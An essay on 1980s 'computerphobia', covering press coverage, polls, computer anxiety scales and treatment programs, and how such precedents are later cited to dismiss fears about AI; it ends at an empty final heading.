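# The "computerphobia" of the 1980s as a precedent for dismissing fears about AI

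## What "computerphobia" meant in the press of the early 1980s

"Computerphobia" was a popular name in the 1980s for fear of computers, hostility towards them or avoidance of them. Journalists, advertisers, office trainers and psychologists used the word, though some of them said "cyberphobia" instead. Writers who think fears about artificial intelligence (AI) are overblown now cite the computerphobes of forty years ago as people who were frightened by a new machine and then got over it. Whether they are a good precedent depends partly on what they were afraid of.

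For most of the 1970s, a computer meant a mainframe, a large machine that specialists ran in a closed, climate-controlled room. Then terminals (keyboards and screens connected to a mainframe) and word processors began to appear on office desks, and in August 1981 IBM, which dominated the mainframe business, released its Personal Computer. Sales of personal computers of all makes were roughly doubling every year. *The Computer Moves In* (Friedrich, 1983), Time magazine's article naming the computer its "Man of the Year", put sales at 724,000 in 1980, 1.4 million in 1981 and an expected 2.8 million in 1982.

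Most Americans still did not have a computer at home. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Computer Use in the United States*, the first official attempt to count computers and their users, is based on a survey from October 1984. About 15 million adults, or 9.1 percent, had a computer at home, and only about half of them used it. About 24 million people, a quarter of all employed adults, used one at work. About three times as many adults therefore used a computer at work as at home, which helps explain why so many of the press stories take place in offices. People who didn't want a computer at home could choose not to buy one, but office workers had less choice about using one at work.

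Researchers came to prefer the milder term "computer anxiety". *Computer anxiety* (Powell, 2013), a review of 276 research articles, gives a standard definition: a tendency to feel uneasy, apprehensive or fearful about using computers now or in the future. In practice, people used the terms interchangeably. Harrington's (1986) thesis listed computerphobia, cyberphobia, computer anxiety and "technostress" as names for one basic condition. None became an established psychiatric diagnosis in its own right. Cleveland Clinic's present-day patient page, *Cyberphobia (Fear of Computers)*, does describe an anxiety disorder that can keep people away from work or school, but hardly anyone in the magazine stories was affected that severely.

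People who judge such episodes afterwards use two more terms. A moral panic is public alarm out of proportion to the actual threat, and a technopanic is a moral panic about a new technology. Anyone who calls computerphobia a technopanic is therefore claiming that the threat was small, and should say which threat they mean. The fears were of at least two kinds. People could be afraid of using computers, because they might break the machine, look stupid or lose status in front of subordinates. They could also be afraid of what computers would do to jobs, privacy or the chances of an accidental war, even if they were comfortable using one. The press called both kinds of fear computerphobia from the start.

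### The stories of 1980 to 1982

The December 1980 cover of the science magazine Discover, titled *Fear of Computers*, showed computer terminals, drawn as if alive, looming over two people at a desk. John Leo wrote the story. According to the magazine's later summary, *Coping With a New Menace—the Computer*, Leo found that a large number of Americans were "computerphobes" and "technopeasants" who suspected that computers would destroy privacy, eliminate jobs, make the television generation even less literate, help grocers cheat customers through the bar codes on cornflakes boxes, and allow a third world war to start "entirely by technical error."

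Leo was plainly enjoying himself when he listed cornflakes alongside nuclear war, but nothing on the list concerns nervousness about using a keyboard. That appeared in his description of executives, who he said hated computers most because they expected to lose their status and their assistants if anyone saw them typing. Publishers and journalists worried that the printed word would disappear.

Leo offered no cure for computerphobia and thought none was needed. He wrote that everyone would accept computers "because there is no alternative." Discover's summary counts this as a correct prediction because the same executives and journalists later carried a BlackBerry or a laptop everywhere. That shows they got over the fear of using computers, but people who use computers everywhere can still have lost some privacy or a job because of them.

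The Christian Science Monitor's *Office computer terminals seen as threat to workers*, from May 1982, reported a warning about computers rather than a phobia. The International Labor Organization, the United Nations agency for work, warned that display terminals threatened thousands of jobs and might endanger health. It also said that employers were having to change their training programs radically.

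That summer the press turned to executives. The Wall Street Journal ran a front-page story on June 24 about managers who resisted paperless technology for their own offices. Time followed with *Dealing with Terminal Phobia*, by Alexander L. Taylor III. The head of a Florida financial institution would not look at computer reports until they had been retyped on white paper. The chairman of a large Atlanta company boasted that he had never touched a keyboard. Even Ray Stata, the president of a company that made computer parts, called the idea of an executive programming in his office unrealistic.

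Several of these executives gave reasons that sound more like impatience than fear. Mervyn Weich, a senior vice president at a retail chain, had tried using a terminal to get information and found it easier to ask an assistant. Paul Stotts, a vice president of a Dallas bank, said that executives delegated such work. The diagnosis of fear came from Kerry Orr, who worked for the computer maker Control Data and said that executives "normally are not honest enough" to admit it. Taylor added that some psychologists thought managers who had built careers on personality and leadership might see a machine full of facts as a rival authority.

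The remedies for computerphobia were practical. Boston's First National Bank set up a center where managers who were embarrassed to fumble for letters in front of others could take individual lessons or borrow a computer for the weekend and practice alone. Manufacturers offered "executive work stations", some with a help button, at prices that could exceed $8,500. Time's *A major U.S. firm introduces its executives to high technology* quoted one embarrassed pupil, the head of a $300 million division, who complained, "I can't find the A on the keyboard."

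In 1982 Digital Equipment, another large computer maker, took the medical language further with an advertisement headlined "Long lasting relief for Computer Anxiety", like one for headache pills. Anne Powell cites the advertisement as an early landmark of the subject.

### Advice, salesmanship and some doubts, 1983 to 1986

Friedrich's article in Time, dated January 3, 1983, is mostly enthusiastic, and the frightened people it describes again work in offices. Secretaries were suspicious of new equipment when it seemed to threaten their jobs. Some senior officials thought typing demeaning. Ted Stout, of an Atlanta office-design firm, said that managers did not understand the computer and were "scared to death of it." But Friedrich also described managers who were drawn to computers because they feared that younger rivals would get ahead by using them. Harold Todd, a bank executive, warned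 that managers who could not work a terminal within three to five years might become "organizationally dysfunctional." Lessons would help the managers, but the secretaries had a quite different complaint, that the equipment threatened their jobs.

Later in 1983, the magazine Personal Computing ran a cover story on computerphobia by Charles Rubin. *When people feared computers* (LaFrance, 2015), an Atlantic article that collects many stories from the period, quotes it at length. Rubin divided computerphobia into fears of breaking the computer, losing power, looking stupid and lacking control. He called it a natural reaction to something unfamiliar, and advised readers to allow themselves to be ignorant for a while, set aside time to learn, go a step at a time, read the documentation, and remember that "you're in charge, not the computer."

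This is sensible advice for a nervous beginner, but it doesn't help a secretary who expects the office to need fewer secretaries. She can be fully in charge of a word processor and still lose her job because of it. Rubin also had doubts about the diagnosis, writing that perhaps people were being led to believe that anyone without a keen interest in personal computers "must be sick."

The people offering treatment for computerphobia often had something to sell or a course to teach. *Perspectives* (March 1984), a column of short items in the computer magazine Hi-Res, quoted Abraham Kandel, chair of computer science at Florida State University, as saying that about 30 percent of adults suffered from cyberphobia and that courses to combat it were necessary. The item mentions no survey to support the figure. Bloom's *An Anxiety Management Approach to Computerphobia*, an article for workplace trainers,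 traced some of the fears to ignorance of what computers could do and most of the rest to failures in training. Bloom acknowledged that industries in a hurry were putting intense pressure on some employees, and that the pressure itself could cause anxiety.

In 1985 The New York Times suggested learning from video lessons on television, a familiar screen. A 1986 advertisement for Gem, software that spared users of IBM's machine from typing commands, offered hope that "even the most dedicated computerphobes in your company" would change their minds. New York magazine was less convinced that fear was the problem. LaFrance reports that in 1986 it complained that the new word processors lacked fun, if their makers meant them as an antidote to computerphobia.

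Another sceptic, a columnist for the computer magazine Compute! (1984), responded that July to Craig Brod, a therapist who regarded everyone as a potential victim of computers. The columnist argued that society had already been through such a change when the car ruined the makers of buggy whips, and that the computer would be no more and no less traumatic. Kandel had similarly likened the fear of computers to earlier fears of telephones and of flying. So in 1984 people were already using the argument from past panics to dismiss fears about computers. The columnist did report Brod's rejoinder that cars had brought severe smog and 50,000 deaths a year on American highways. Brod had also pointed out that many people who worked with computers had yet to see the labor savings that the manufacturers promised.

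*Bluff won't hide all high-tech phobias*, by Gareth Powell, appeared in the New Zealand newspaper The Press on November 12, 1985, five years after Leo's story, and still presented the executive's fear as a discovery. Powell described an "inordinate fear of computers" and a need to disguise it, and said the problem was so new that it had no name yet. The sufferers were senior managers, chiefly in Australia and Japan, who watched juniors handle machines that they themselves could not switch on. They hid their fear with remarks about leaving that sort of thing to "the bean counters." Powell admitted that such remarks were true in a limited sense, and he partly blamed computer professionals and their jargon. His remedy was to learn the language of both management and computing, and he warned that those who did not faced slow promotion or early retirement. As evidence, he cited a Japanese research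 institute that had counted 172 listed companies that changed their president in five months. The institute said the most common reason was that older men could not keep up with technology.

### Two fears under one word

Any fear among Taylor's executives, Rubin's beginners and Gareth Powell's bluffing managers was a fear of using computers. The labor organization's warning and nearly all of Leo's list concern what computers would do. Other reports of the time are only about this second kind of fear, and some of the people in them knew the machines very well. For instance, *Want to be a programmer?* (The Press, August 1983) quoted a Mr Boswell, who counted 38 programming aids that would "help get rid of programmers." He said that if he were a programmer he would start worrying, and practice with computers would not have removed that worry.

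Friedrich's article has a still clearer case in Joseph Weizenbaum, a professor of computing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Weizenbaum argued that computer enthusiasts had no sense of limits and ignored every human problem that would not fit on a machine. Whether or not he was right, his objection did not come from a fear of using computers.

Remedies differ accordingly. In The Press' *Social impact of 'information age'* (1983), a Mr Jenkins, speaking for trade unions, wanted pregnant women kept away from display screens, told an audience of managers that middle managers were the group most under threat, and looked to the unions to bring about change. The Press' *Computer threat to privacy?* (1986) described a company that pooled marketing lists to find likely customers, and its manager said that people who objected could have their details removed. Union bargaining and the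 right to be left off a list require something of an employer or a company, whereas training requires something of the frightened person.

The word computerphobia blurred this difference, in scholarship as well as in journalism. The historian Ginevra Sanvitale, in *Fear of Falling Behind and the Medicalization of Computer Attitudes* (2019), finds the first scholarly definition in a 1981 article by Timothy Jay. Jay listed resistance to talking or even thinking about computers, fear or anxiety towards them, and hostile or aggressive thoughts about them. His example of aggression was a slogan about folding and mutilating punched cards, which fed data into computers. The slogan came from the student protests at Berkeley in the 1960s, and Sanvitale points out that the students were objecting to a particular vision of technology and were not afraid of the machines. *Women and Computers*, a 1996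 book that LaFrance quotes, still listed both a fear of physically touching the computer and the feeling "that you can be replaced by a machine" as symptoms.

Part of the explanation may be that people used computers to talk about other things. Turkle (1980), in *Computer as Rorschach*, argued that people used their dealings with computers to work through personal and political concerns far removed from the machine's practical uses. The label was also convenient for people who wanted to modernize quickly. *Robotophobia hits Russia* (1983), in The Press, reported that the Soviet newspaper Pravda blamed "psychological conservatism" and a fear of anything new among managers and workers, and wanted more effort to change their attitudes and force change on factories.

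The press also discussed the fear that thinking machines might overtake people, which is the one closest to present fears about AI but is not among Rubin's four. An early-1980s essay in Time discussed it after a factory robot had crushed a man to death in Japan, and traced the idea back to Samuel Butler's 1872 satire *Erewhon*.

### What the polls found

Opinion polls from the same years fit poorly with the idea that the public was frightened of computers. In January 1980 The Christian Science Monitor's *US weighs computers* reported a national survey by the pollster Louis Harris. Sixty percent of Americans thought computers had improved the quality of life, slightly more than half saw a threat to privacy, and 80 percent thought computers made it easier to obtain confidential information improperly. Since 60 and 80 add up to 140, at least 40 percent must have thought both that computers had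 improved life and that they made this kind of misuse easier.

Time's own telephone poll of 1,019 registered voters in December 1982 had similar results. Friedrich reported that respondents saw dangers of unemployment and dehumanization, but 67 percent expected the computer revolution to eventually raise living standards and 68 percent expected it to improve their children's education.

Harris polled people on the subject again in September 1983, with a sample of 1,256 and funding from a telephone company. Eighty-four percent were convinced that it would be easy to assemble a file on them containing their credit records, jobs, phone calls and trips, and 69 percent thought the monitored society of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* was at least "somewhat close." The first answer is a belief about what was technically possible, which a person could hold without alarm. The second does sound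 like alarm, though the question's reference to Orwell's book may have prompted it, since 1984 was about to begin. If Kandel's 30 percent was roughly right, most of the people who gave the Orwell answer were not computerphobes in his sense.

The word became much more common during these years. The Western Journal's *AI-Paranoia Is Nothing New* describes LaFrance's graph from Google's data on words in books, in which "computerphobia" is nearly absent until the late 1970s, climbs steeply from about 1980 and peaks in the middle of the decade. The graph is poor evidence of how many people were afraid, because it counts every use of the word, including uses by people selling cures and by people who doubted the condition existed. Some of the mid-decade rise came from universities. Sanvitale cites a count by the social psychologist Martin Bauer in which publications on computerphobia and computer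 anxiety peaked in 1985 and 1986, and by the end of the decade there were almost 300 academic articles and dissertations on the topic.

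## How psychologists measured and treated computer anxiety

Most academics who wrote about computer anxiety in the 1980s measured it the same way. They asked students or employees to rate their agreement with short statements about computers, usually on a scale from 1 to 5, and added up the ratings. The totals are better evidence than a journalist's anecdotes or Abraham Kandel's unsupported figure of 30 percent. But what a total means depends on the statements, and some of them had little to do with fear.

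### From attitudes to anxiety

In 1963 Robert Lee, a social psychologist at IBM, ran what later researchers regarded as the first American survey of attitudes towards computers, and published it in 1970. According to Sanvitale, the survey's favorable statements were that computers were speeding up scientific progress and played an important part in the space program. Lee found that people with unfavorable attitudes tended to believe that the government owed everyone a comfortable life and that business needed more government control. Sanvitale sees anti-communism behind this part of the research. Whether or not Sanvitale is right, attitudes that go together with views about government look more like opinions than anxiety.

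The students who protested at Berkeley in the 1960s thought that universities were standardizing people, and they used computer punched cards to make the point. In 1970 a federal commission told the President and Congress that these protests showed "fears" of depersonalization, standardization and conformity. Timothy Jay's 1981 definition of computerphobia also treated the complaint as a fear, using the protesters' slogan as an example of hostility. Yet some people who shared the students' concerns worked with computers for a living. Sanvitale mentions Ted Nelson, who devoted a section of a 1974 book to attacking computer-assisted teaching, and the engineer Lee Felsenstein, who drew on the work of Ivan Illich, a radical critic of schools.

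The psychologists who built questionnaires after Jay mostly used narrower definitions. Maurer and Simonson (1984) limited theirs to fear or apprehension about using computers. Loyd and Gressard's Computer Attitude Scale, from the same year, had ten statements each on anxiety, liking and confidence, so researchers could distinguish students who were afraid of computers from those who were bored by them. Heinssen, Glass and Knight (1987) described people who worried about being embarrassed, looking stupid or damaging the equipment. Charles Rubin had listed nearly the same fears for readers of Personal Computing.

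### One scale worked through

Heinssen, Glass and Knight called their questionnaire the Computer Anxiety Rating Scale. It lasted well: Powell found that between 2005 and 2009 researchers used it more than twice as often as its nearest rival. It has 19 statements. A person who strongly agrees with "I feel apprehensive about using computers" gets 5 points. For a confident statement, such as "I am confident I can learn computer skills", the scoring runs the other way, and strong agreement gets 1 point. Totals can therefore run from 19 to 95. (The University of Salford's *Computer Anxiety Rating Scale*, a guide for researchers, gives the maximum as 99, but nineteen fives make 95.)

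Some researchers used a version with 20 statements, on which totals run from 20 to 100 and neutral answers throughout give a score of 60. Glass and Knight (1988), in *Cognitive Factors in Computer Anxiety*, reported a mean of 46.80 on this version, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the mean) of 11.58. The mean was below 60, so the average respondent leaned towards not being anxious. If scores followed a bell curve, only about 2 percent of people would reach 70, which is two standard deviations above the mean, but at least one respondent scored 93.

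A score of 60 is only the neutral midpoint of the scale, and Glass and Knight showed in an experiment with students that people below it could still have some difficulty with computers. They picked students at random from the most anxious and least anxious thirds of a group of 135, and 59 took part. The "high-anxious" students averaged 57.38 on the scale, still slightly below neutral, and the others averaged 33.43. Each student used an Apple II Plus to work through three tasks that needed no previous knowledge of computers. Towards the end of the first task, the program produced an error message and a loud beep, whatever the student had done, and then asked the student to rate their anxiety from 0 to 100.

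The high-anxious students rated their anxiety at 51 on average after the beep, up from 41 at the start, while the others went from 20 to 22. The high-anxious group also noticed more bodily sensations, such as sweating hands, and ticked more negative thoughts on a checklist. They took almost 18 minutes over the tasks, compared with 12 for the others, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. The two groups did not differ reliably in how many errors they made. So students who scored near neutral on the questionnaire could be anxious at a computer and still do the work.

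### How common it was

Several estimates of how many people were computerphobic are close to 30 percent. Glass and Knight cite surveys of college students and business people, published in 1984, in which 25 percent had mild computerphobia and another 5 percent had something more serious. The two figures add up to the 30 percent that Kandel quoted the same year, perhaps from similar surveys. In Glass and Knight's own research, 32 percent of undergraduates and 55 percent of an adult education group said they felt intimidated by computers. *Stress, attitudes and personality in computing in students (1990-1993)* (Giannoutsos, 2004) summarizes the mostly informal surveys from before 1983, in which about a third of office workers had some computer anxiety and a few had sweaty palms or mild nausea.

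The agreement means less than it seems to, because researchers counted even mild reluctance. A 1990s review that Giannoutsos quotes also arrived at about a third, and described that third as "ranging from a preference not to use computers" to palpitations at the thought of one. Those conditions are very different, since few of the many people who prefer not to drive, for example, panic in a car.

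Journalists focused on anxious managers, but Howard and Smith (1986), in *Computer anxiety in management*, concluded that anxiety among managers was neither as extensive nor as severe as informal surveys in the business press had suggested. Estimates for students could be higher. Giannoutsos cites a figure of up to 50 percent of college students from a 1990 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) by Larry Rosen and Phyllisann Maguire.

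### Relaxation, clear thinking and practice

Bloom thought that trainers could not simply talk people out of computer anxiety. A trainee with an entirely rational view of computers might still be tense, and the tension would distract them from the lesson. They would then learn badly, lose confidence and become more tense. Bloom's remedy was nine modules, most of them five to ten minutes long, that a trainer could spread through an ordinary computer course. Trainees learned to take a deep breath, tense their muscles and let go while exhaling. They practiced this on error messages that the trainer had arranged, and learned to replace worrying thoughts with encouraging ones.

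One advantage of relaxation, according to Bloom, was that trainees could feel more at ease "regardless of their anxieties." The anxieties Bloom listed ranged from breaking the computer to threats to the nature of a person's job. Relaxation might well help with both, but only the fear of breaking the computer is likely to be mistaken.

The largest treatment effort was the Computerphobia Reduction Program, which the U.S. Department of Education funded from 1985 to 1988. The psychologists who ran it did not rely on practice alone, because in five studies of over 450 university students they had found that experience with computers neither reduced anxiety nor improved attitudes. They also found that anxiety about computers, attitudes towards them, and the thoughts and feelings people had about using them were nearly independent of one another, so people could approve or disapprove of computers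 whether or not they were anxious about them. White students, for example, were more anxious than nonwhite students but had more positive attitudes.

Rosen, Sears and Weil (1993), in *Treating technophobia*, evaluated the program, which offered two kinds of individual treatment and one of group treatment over five weeks. The methods included relaxation and cognitive restructuring, in which people learn to notice a negative thought, stop it and replace it with a positive one. The 162 clients were students on a course that required computer use. They became less anxious and more positive, and their anxiety changed more in five weeks than comparable students' anxiety did in ten-week computer courses. Forty-one clients came back six months later. They had kept their gains, and half said they would now consider a career involving computers.

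These results are good but limited. The follow-up covered only a quarter of those who started. People who dropped out of treatment had been more anxious than those who stayed, so the program did best with people who needed it less. The evaluation summary also gives two figures for how much treatment reduced the number of students dropping out of their computer course, a halving and an eightfold fall, which can't both describe the same thing. The three kinds of treatment worked equally well, so it is unclear how much the particular techniques mattered. Demand was also modest. Sanvitale quotes Rosen's admission, in the final report to the funders, that students "did not flock in droves" and that persuading people to come had taken much more effort than the team expected.

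### Whether the anxiety faded

Researchers disagreed early on about whether computer anxiety would fade. Many assumed that it was confined to older adults who had not used computers at school, and that it would fade as they retired. Weinberg, one of the first to study it, predicted in 1983 that it would spread as computers reached people with no aptitude for technical subjects. In 1998 the psychologist Mark Brosnan, quoted by Giannoutsos, wrote that the assumption about older adults was not holding up, because some studies found that children were becoming anxious at earlier ages and that people over fifty were less anxious than people under thirty.

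The number of publications cannot settle this, and scholars disagree on that number. Powell left the 1980s out of the 276-article review because research was just beginning, with four articles in scholarly journals in 1988, whereas Martin Bauer counted almost 300 publications by the end of the decade. Much of the gap comes from how they searched. Bauer included dissertations and counted work on computerphobia as well as computer anxiety. Powell searched three databases, two of them devoted to business, for peer-reviewed articles with the exact phrase "computer anxiety" in the abstract, and acknowledged that other databases would have turned up more, particularly in education. Powell found at least as many articles from the 2000s as from the 1990s, but that only shows that academics had not lost interest.

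About 80 percent of the 89 studies of experience in Powell's review found that people with more computer experience were less anxious. Cohen and Waugh (1989), for instance, found a correlation of −0.48 among 152 psychology students, which is fairly strong for research of this kind. These results seem to contradict the five studies by Rosen's group, but most of the studies Powell reviewed surveyed people only once, so they could not show whether experience made people less anxious or anxious people avoided computers.

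Studies that followed people over time are more useful for judging whether experience reduced anxiety, but their results were mixed. *The effects of instruction about computers and their operation on computer anxiety* compared students who took a twelve-week computer class with students in a class on social issues, and found that anxiety fell both immediately and over the longer term. Giannoutsos followed three yearly groups of psychology students, whose practical classes involved computers, and found that their attitudes became less favorable over the year. The fall was steepest among those with the most experience, who had started with the most favorable attitudes and so had further to fall. Experience and training probably helped most people, but the quality of the experience mattered. Powell cites studies in which people whose first encounter with a computer had been relaxed and pleasant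 were less anxious later.

The typical student was not very anxious about computers in the 1980s, and average scores hardly changed over the next twenty years. In *An Examination Of The Factor Structure Of The Computer Anxiety Rating Scale* (2004), Havelka and Beasley reported a mean of 42.1 for 331 business students on a 20-item version of the scale. They compared this with the mean of 43.58 for psychology students tested by Heinssen, Glass and Knight in the 1980s, and concluded that anxiety among undergraduates was low and fairly stable. More than 90 percent of the business students scored below the neutral 60. Even the most worrying statement, about destroying a large amount of information by hitting the wrong key, got an average answer just below neutral. A few students were still very anxious twenty years after the magazine stories, including one who scored 96.

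Other comparisons suggest that the anxiety changed rather than disappeared. Powell cites Popovich and colleagues (2008), who compared students in 1986 with students in 2005. A student's sex helped to predict anxiety in 1986 but not in 2005, and the link between anxiety and a negative attitude to computers was twice as strong in 2005. Bozionelos (2001), also in Powell's review, found less anxiety among more experienced people, as most researchers did, but more among undergraduates than graduate students. The difference between the student groups does not fit the expectation that the problem would vanish with each younger generation, though the graduates' longer education may explain it.

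Anxious people often used computers anyway. Powell found that about 40 percent of 23 studies showed no link between anxiety and the intention to use computers, and about half of 35 studies showed no link between anxiety and performance. So the fact that executives later carried laptops and BlackBerrys does not prove that all of them were at ease with computers.

Worries about what computers would do seem to have followed a different course from worries about using them. Havelka and Beasley found that students with more than five years' experience of computers were less anxious about using them and more confident of learning than other students. But the experienced students were no less bothered by the two statements about power and control, which concerned becoming dependent on computers and disliking machines "smarter than I am." Two statements are thin evidence, but a survey of older adults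 found a similar pattern. *Study Says Older Adults Less Negative About Personal Computers* (2005) reports that the proportion who agreed that some people cannot be taught computer skills fell from 62.2 percent in 1989 to 42.4 percent in 1999, while the proportion who thought that computers isolate people by preventing normal social contact rose from 26.6 to 50.6 percent.

### Social criticism as a symptom

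In 1995 Bauer accused this line of research of medicalization, meaning that it extended medical expertise to new parts of life in a way that helps to control people who do not conform. Bauer thought designers could instead learn from resistance to computers what was wrong with the machines. Lori Reed (2000) made a related argument that readers learned from stories of computerphobia in the popular press which ways of relating to a computer were appropriate. Sanvitale traced the process back to the 1960s and linked it to the American fear of falling behind in the Cold War. In this account, officials and researchers turned a national worry about technology into a personal failing that citizens were supposed to fix.

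The questionnaires provide the best evidence for the critics. One statement in Raub's (1981) questionnaire read "In the future, power will be concentrated in the hands of the technology elite." On another questionnaire, agreeing that computers were dehumanizing to society counted as a negative attitude. Maurer's measure of computer anxiety included the statement "I look forward to a time when computers are more widely used", so a person could score as more anxious simply by not looking forward to this. The Computerphobia Reduction Program had the broadest definition. Its staff could call someone computerphobic solely for negative attitudes about the "societal impact" of computers. That definition might have included Joseph Weizenbaum, the computing professor who thought enthusiasts had no sense of limits.

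This criticism applies to some scales more than others. Raub scored views on computers' effect on society separately from anxiety about using them, and nearly all of the Computer Anxiety Rating Scale is about using and learning to use computers. Havelka and Beasley conceded that the two statements about power and control may express a negative attitude rather than anxiety. Researchers and journalists went wrong when they grouped such attitudes with anxiety under the name "computerphobia". Rosen's group had the least excuse, since its own studies had found that anxiety and attitudes were nearly independent.

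Sanvitale also goes a little too far in arguing that the researchers blamed the user and never considered that the technology might be badly designed. Bloom complained in 1985 of terse error messages and of jargon-filled manuals written by technical people who did not take the beginner's point of view, although Bloom's remedy for the error messages was to teach trainees to relax when they saw one. By 1990, according to Powell, one article for personnel managers had recommended better system design to reduce anxiety, and another study had found less anxiety where the systems were better.

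Most researchers accepted that the majority of their subjects did not have an anxiety disorder by the standards of American psychiatry. Rosen eventually broadened the subject, preferring the word "technostress" and saying in The EDU Ledger's *Overcoming a fear of PCs* that "essentially everybody is feeling stressed out by technology." If so, feeling stressed by a computer does not mean that something is wrong with the person.

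The distress was still real. Sanvitale does not deny that clinical cases existed, and the anxious students in Glass and Knight's experiment had sweaty hands and discouraging thoughts over tasks they were capable of finishing. Many of the 162 students in Rosen's program had a course to pass, and five weeks of treatment seems to have helped them with it, though the treatment could not have shown whether computers would concentrate power in the hands of a technological elite.

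## How the 1980s stories came to be cited against AI fears

According to LaFrance, people stopped talking about computerphobia in the 1990s, when they began to worry about cyberspace instead. LaFrance's 2015 Atlantic article, which Mashable reprinted, brought the word back into use, though its argument is slight. LaFrance wrote that people often respond to a big change in technology with a flurry of anxieties. They once wondered whether the telephone might reach the dead, and by 2015 they wondered whether iPhones made them stupid or lazy.

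LaFrance did not mention AI or say that the fears of the 1980s had been foolish. The article quotes a 1985 book by Paul Strassmann, who thought that learning to use a computer was more like learning a musical instrument than following a toaster's instructions. If he was right, beginners had some reason to be nervous.

### From nostalgia to "paranoia"

The Western Journal, a conservative American news site, later made the argument about AI in an article on "AI-paranoia" published no later than May 2024. The writer first claims that new technologies always produce new anxieties, then gives computerphobia as an example that people who grew up in the 1980s may have forgotten. The writer cites LaFrance's graph and Charles Rubin's advice to beginners as proof that the fear was real, and finds it unsurprising that *The Terminator*, a film about self-aware machines, topped the American box office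 for two weeks in 1984.

The writer says that a phobia is irrational by definition, though sometimes we notice the irrationality only in hindsight, and that personal computers "did not destroy human society in the 1980s."

The rest of the article is mainly about work. The writer thinks that the feeling of being replaceable by a machine is perhaps the most significant of the symptoms LaFrance had quoted. The writer says that such anxieties about jobs have always existed and that "they have always failed to materialize," citing a study by economists at the consulting firm Deloitte. The economists used census data for England and Wales going back to 1871 and called technology a "great job-creating machine." The writer then turns to 2019, when the presidential candidates Andrew Yang and Bill de Blasio were warning about automation. Jean Vilbert, a professor of law and economics in São Paulo,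 asked that year whether the outcry over robots and AI was really paranoia.

The article implies its conclusion about AI rather than stating it. Its headline uses the word "paranoia", and it ends by observing that computerphobia reminds us we have known such anxieties before. The implied argument is that people feared computers, society survived, and the predicted loss of work never came, so we should discount fears about AI in the same way. Rubin's advice and the Deloitte study support different parts of this argument. Rubin was calming people who were afraid to use a computer, and Deloitte's economists were counting jobs. The article touches on the fear that AI might escape human control only in its reference to *The Terminator*.

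### The Pessimists Archive

The Pessimists Archive, a website and newsletter, collects more precedents in the form of old news clippings that express alarm about technologies that were then new. Louis Anslow, whom The Daily Beast describes as a writer and technologist, founded and curates it. The project's stated belief is that looking back at old fears is "the best antidote to fear of the new." It also aims to help people avoid "incumbent protectionism", in which established businesses use alarm to keep out competitors.

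The Archive openly takes a side, thanking its supporters for backing it "in the name of encouraging and defending technological progress." The Abundance Institute, an American organization that promotes new technology, lists Anslow as a fellow. This helps explain which clippings get in, though it does not make them false. The site invites readers to contribute clippings and gives no rule for choosing among them. In practice, Anslow favors alarm about things that now seem ordinary. The "new archival finds" in one newsletter included a doctor's worry from 1889 that electric light was bad for the eyes and a report from 1903 of beauty filters for photographs. This is a reasonable way to collect old fears, but the collection cannot be used to measure how often warnings prove right.

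The Archive has published several items about computers in the 1980s, most of them about people who expected too little of computers. In 2021 it posted a Bismarck Tribune story from January 1987 about students leaving the field as the computer "fad" faded. A 2022 newsletter described a televised exchange from 1983 about whether the home computer would fade like the Hula Hoop. Michael Dertouzos, who ran the computer science laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said that the revolution would really begin when several million machines were connected. Joseph Weizenbaum replied, "I think that won't work." He compared home computers to home movie cameras, which he said were of little use to people without good ideas. The Archive's writer noted the irony that amateur video now fills TikTok. Weizenbaum was wrong about networks, but that prediction had little to do with the objection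 that computer enthusiasts ignored human problems.

Even some people who made personal computers had doubts about them. *Why Steve Wozniak Dismissed PCs and Steve Jobs Didn't*, a May 2024 post from Pessimists Archive, recalls that Apple co-founder Wozniak told an interviewer in 1985 that the home computer might be a dying fad. He said paper worked just as well for balancing a checkbook and cost less. John Sculley, then Apple's chief executive, said the home computer market did not exist. The post calls this mistake "beta bias", judging a new technology by the limits of its early versions. This is an odd lesson to use against people who fear AI, since many of them also expect today's limits not to last.

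Two other posts come closer to describing fear of computers. Pessimists Archive's *When the Mac Ruined Writing* is about a 1990 paper by Marcia Peoples Halio, who taught English at the University of Delaware. Halio found that 30 percent of students who wrote on a Macintosh used complex sentences, compared with 50 percent of those who used an IBM machine. Newspapers liked the idea that icons and a mouse could suppress creativity. Critics pointed out that Halio had no control groups and that less academic students may have chosen the Macintosh. A 1995 study contradicted Halio's findings. The post ends by suggesting that readers remember the episode when they meet new writing tools.

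The other post, from March 2023, covers a century of fears that machines would take all the jobs. Its part on the 1980s is about fears of what computers would do, and mentions a New York Times article titled "A Robot is After Your Job" and economists who wondered whether full employment would ever be possible again.

None of the newsletter's posts up to spring 2026 has "computerphobia" in its web address. So although the Archive has many precedents from the personal computer era, someone who cites it is not necessarily citing computerphobia as a precedent.

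### The Archive in the argument about AI

In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, the Archive became useful to people arguing about AI. That March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

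Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, responded in June with an essay on how AI would save the world. He wrote that the Pessimists Archive had documented technology-driven moral panics over the decades and that their history "makes the pattern vividly clear." He also conceded that many technologies have led to bad outcomes and that a moral panic does not show that there is nothing to worry about. People who repeat his argument often leave this out. He objected that panic inflates what may be a legitimate concern until it is harder to deal with.

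In November 2023 Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the AI research team Google Brain, recommended the site for its record of alarm about electricity, bicycles, elevators and radio. He wondered whether statements about human extinction from AI would appear there too, once the alarm had died down. The joke depends on the alarm turning out to be mistaken, which is the point in dispute.

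Andreessen had added that this was not even the first panic about AI, and the Archive does have closer precedents than computerphobia. In June 2023 it published a post on Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, as "the original AI doomer". Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* covers the same story. Wiener was warning about thinking machines by 1948, and his fear is unlikely to have come from a lack of understanding. Arthur Samuel of IBM later replied that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will of its own.

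The Archive also published a direct attack on the fear of extinction. *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (McKenzie, 2023) compared Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone, with the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who predicted mass famine in 1968. The world's population then doubled, while agricultural efficiency tripled. Yudkowsky had likened people fighting a superhuman AI to a child playing a strong chess program. McKenzie objected that chess, unlike the real world, is a bounded game that a computer can practice millions of times. McKenzie also said that the people who signed the pause letter, who included Steve Wozniak, should be ashamed.

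### A panic with no precedent

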